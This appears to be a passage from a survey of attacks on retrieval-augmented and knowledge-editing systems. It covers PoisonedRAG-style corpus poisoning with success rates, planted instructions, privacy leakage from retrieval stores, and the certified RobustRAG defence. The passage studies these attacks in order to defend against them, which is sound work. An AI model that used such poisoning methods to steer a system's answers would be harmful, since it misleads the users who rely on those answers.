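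Even a nonsense passage planted in MeLLo's store could also do harm. If it ranked first, the model would not receive the real edit. Nothing would contradict the model's draft answer, so it would give the old answer. A few such passages could therefore undo many edits at once, although a developer who read the store would notice them immediately.

### Changing the answer as well as the results

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that plants false texts in an outside store of facts. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. Each planted text has to meet a retrieval condition, meaning the retriever returns it for that question, and a generation condition, meaning a model that reads it gives the false answer. Zou's team wrote a separate part of each text for each condition. The part for the generation condition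 was a plausible short account, in this case of Cook's surprise move from Apple.

They planted five texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. The system used Contriever, retrieved five texts per question, and passed them to Google's PaLM 2. They compared their attack with simpler ones:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Model gave the chosen false answer |
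|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| Zhong's nonsense passages | 99% | 1% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 96% | 97% |

Zhong's passages filled nearly all the results but almost never produced the false answer, which they weren't designed to do, since they contain no answer. The 1% figure also doesn't measure whether the model could still answer correctly once nonsense passages had replaced the useful ones.

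The third row is perhaps the most worrying for anyone running an open collection. An ordinary false article about the subject, with nothing added to attract the retriever, still changed 69% of the answers. On HotpotQA, another set of Wikipedia questions, such articles changed every answer. A filter that looks for nonsense won't catch well-written false text, and Zou and colleagues found that neither such a filter nor rewording the question before the search was a sufficient defence.

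### How far these attacks hold in realistic systems

PoisonedRAG reached its 97% under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so almost all the text passed to the model gave the false account. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the system retrieves more planted texts than correct ones.

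*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a range of attacks on five standard datasets and ten expanded ones with more relevant text. Most attacks worked well on the standard datasets, and simple attacks often did as well as complex ones. Success rates fell consistently as the collections grew, because the planted texts competed with more genuine ones.

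Real systems also process documents before searching them, for example by cutting long ones into chunks. This can separate the text that gets a document retrieved from the text that states the false answer. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only when documents were short enough to avoid being cut up.

Attackers have adapted, however. Without access to the weights of the retriever or the language model, *ADMIT* (2025) attacked fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. Planted text made up less than one part in a million of the collection, but the attack changed the verdict in 86% of cases on average, across 11 language models and 4 retrievers. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites a report by security researchers at Zenity Labs that one document was enough to mislead Microsoft 365 Copilot reliably.

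*ToxicRAG* (2026) is the closest case to a store of edits. It plants a single document for each question and presents it as a knowledge update, without direct instructions to the model, which are easier to spot. *ToxicRAG* was tested on four language models and three datasets. Results varied by dataset and retriever, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the systems they tested.

A store of edits has little of the protection that large collections offer, because it usually holds one sentence about each fact, with no genuine passages to outnumber a false one. With MeLLo, a planted sentence in the right format would also override the model's draft answer, as a real edit does.

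### A defence with a guarantee

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but a stronger attack may appear later. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), by Xiang, Wu and colleagues including Zhong, proposes a defence that comes with a proof. The method, RobustRAG, works in the second stage of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), when a model writes an answer from the passages a search has found.

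An ordinary system puts all the passages into one prompt, so a single bad one can affect how the model reads the rest, for instance by telling it to ignore them. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a bad passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

The guarantee is easiest to see in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the highest mountain, and an attacker can plant one:

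1. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, so nine genuine passages remain.
2. Answering from each of these, the model chooses Everest six times, K2 twice and Kilimanjaro once.
3. The planted passage adds one vote at most, so K2 can reach three votes, and Everest still wins with six.

Whatever the attacker writes, the result is guaranteed whenever the winner's lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. If the nine votes had split five to four, one planted vote could have produced a tie, so the result would not have been guaranteed.

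Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and then prompts the model to answer from the frequent keywords alone. A planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.

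Suppose a keyword needs two mentions to stay and there is one planted passage. Words with two genuine mentions always stay and words with none never get in, so the attacker controls only the words with exactly one. To certify the answer, the program tries every combination of those words, has the model answer each time, and records the worst result. If there are more than 15 such words, the program offers no guarantee.

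Xiang's team tested this version on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, using ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage for each. The planted passage contained either a false account, as in PoisonedRAG, or an instruction to give a false answer. "Guaranteed" is the share of questions that the system is certain to answer correctly whatever the planted passage contains.

| Model and system | No attack | False account | Planted instruction | Guaranteed |
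|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 69% | 16% | 5% | none |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 61% | 9% | 1% | none |
| Llama-2-7B, RobustRAG | 64% | 64% | 64% | 34% |

The ordinary systems' accuracy nearly collapsed, while RobustRAG's hardly changed. RobustRAG's accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the last two columns. With Mistral, no attack using one planted passage can push accuracy below 38% on these questions, but a better attack than the two tested might push it below 72%.

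### What the defence costs

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as an ordinary system. It was about as accurate on short answers but did worse on longer text. A language model judge scored Mistral's short biographies 78.4 out of 100 with the ordinary system, 64.8 with RobustRAG's keyword version, and 71.2 with a version that combines the model's word probabilities at each step.

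Letting the model answer from several passages at a time recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it weakens the guarantee because one bad passage then spoils the answer from its whole group.

The guarantee also shrinks as more bad passages reach the model, and disappears when they make up five of the ten. Xiang's team argues that one or a few is realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That is much less certain with a retriever like Contriever, since PoisonedRAG's texts took nearly all of the top five places. Xiang's team says defences also need to cover the search stage.

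The RobustRAG paper tests only single-hop questions. For multi-hop questions, it suggests splitting each one into subquestions, as MeLLo does, and applying RobustRAG to each subquestion. The final answer would then be guaranteed only if the answer to every subquestion were. If 38% of subquestions had a guaranteed answer and the hops were independent, only about 14% of two-hop questions would have guaranteed answers at both hops.

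The larger difficulty for a store of edits is that voting needs several sources. If the store holds one true sentence and one planted sentence about the same fact, counting them cannot show which is right. Adding a general collection such as Wikipedia would supply more votes, but most older documents would support the old fact. After a change of Prime Minister, the majority would be wrong for some time, so a defence based on voting could reject a true update for the same reason it rejects a false one.

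### What a store can leak

An outside store can also leak its contents. Huang, Gupta and colleagues, including Zhong, studied this risk in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023), which covers models that consult an outside memory, as TRIME does. They treated about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as private and tried to extract phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses by prompting GPT-2. They recovered 28 of these details after fine-tuning the model on the emails, 35 when the emails were only in the outside store, and 54 with both. Fine-tuning leaked more whole passages than the store did, 620 compared with 591. Replacing the personal details with dummy text in both the store and the training data cut the number recovered from 54 to zero and raised perplexity only from 16.12 to 16.51. But this works only for details that a program can recognise,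 and the team tested one small model on one set of emails.

### Who may write to a store of edits

*TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against poisoned passages, notes that these attacks require "only corpus access", so the attacker needs no access to the model. If the collection is open, the attacker can be anyone. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents and add that an insider could plant text in a company's private collection.

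A developer could restrict a store of edits much more tightly by letting only a few named people add to it, requiring a source for each change, and recording who made it. These controls matter most if edits enter the store automatically. For example, a system that copied every Wikidata change into its store would let any Wikidata volunteer change the model's answers.

Weight editing has the same problem. If a false fact gets onto the list of edits, ROME or MEMIT will write it into the weights just as it would a true one.

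The format of the store can limit the damage. A knowledge graph like KEDKG's holds only fact triples, so it can't contain a nonsense passage that matches every question. A false fact about Twitter's chief executive should affect only questions that involve Twitter. But new entries in KEDKG replace old ones, so a false entry would erase the true one.

A more accurate retriever wouldn't solve this either. It would miss fewer of the edits a question needs, but it would find a well-written false edit as reliably as a true one.
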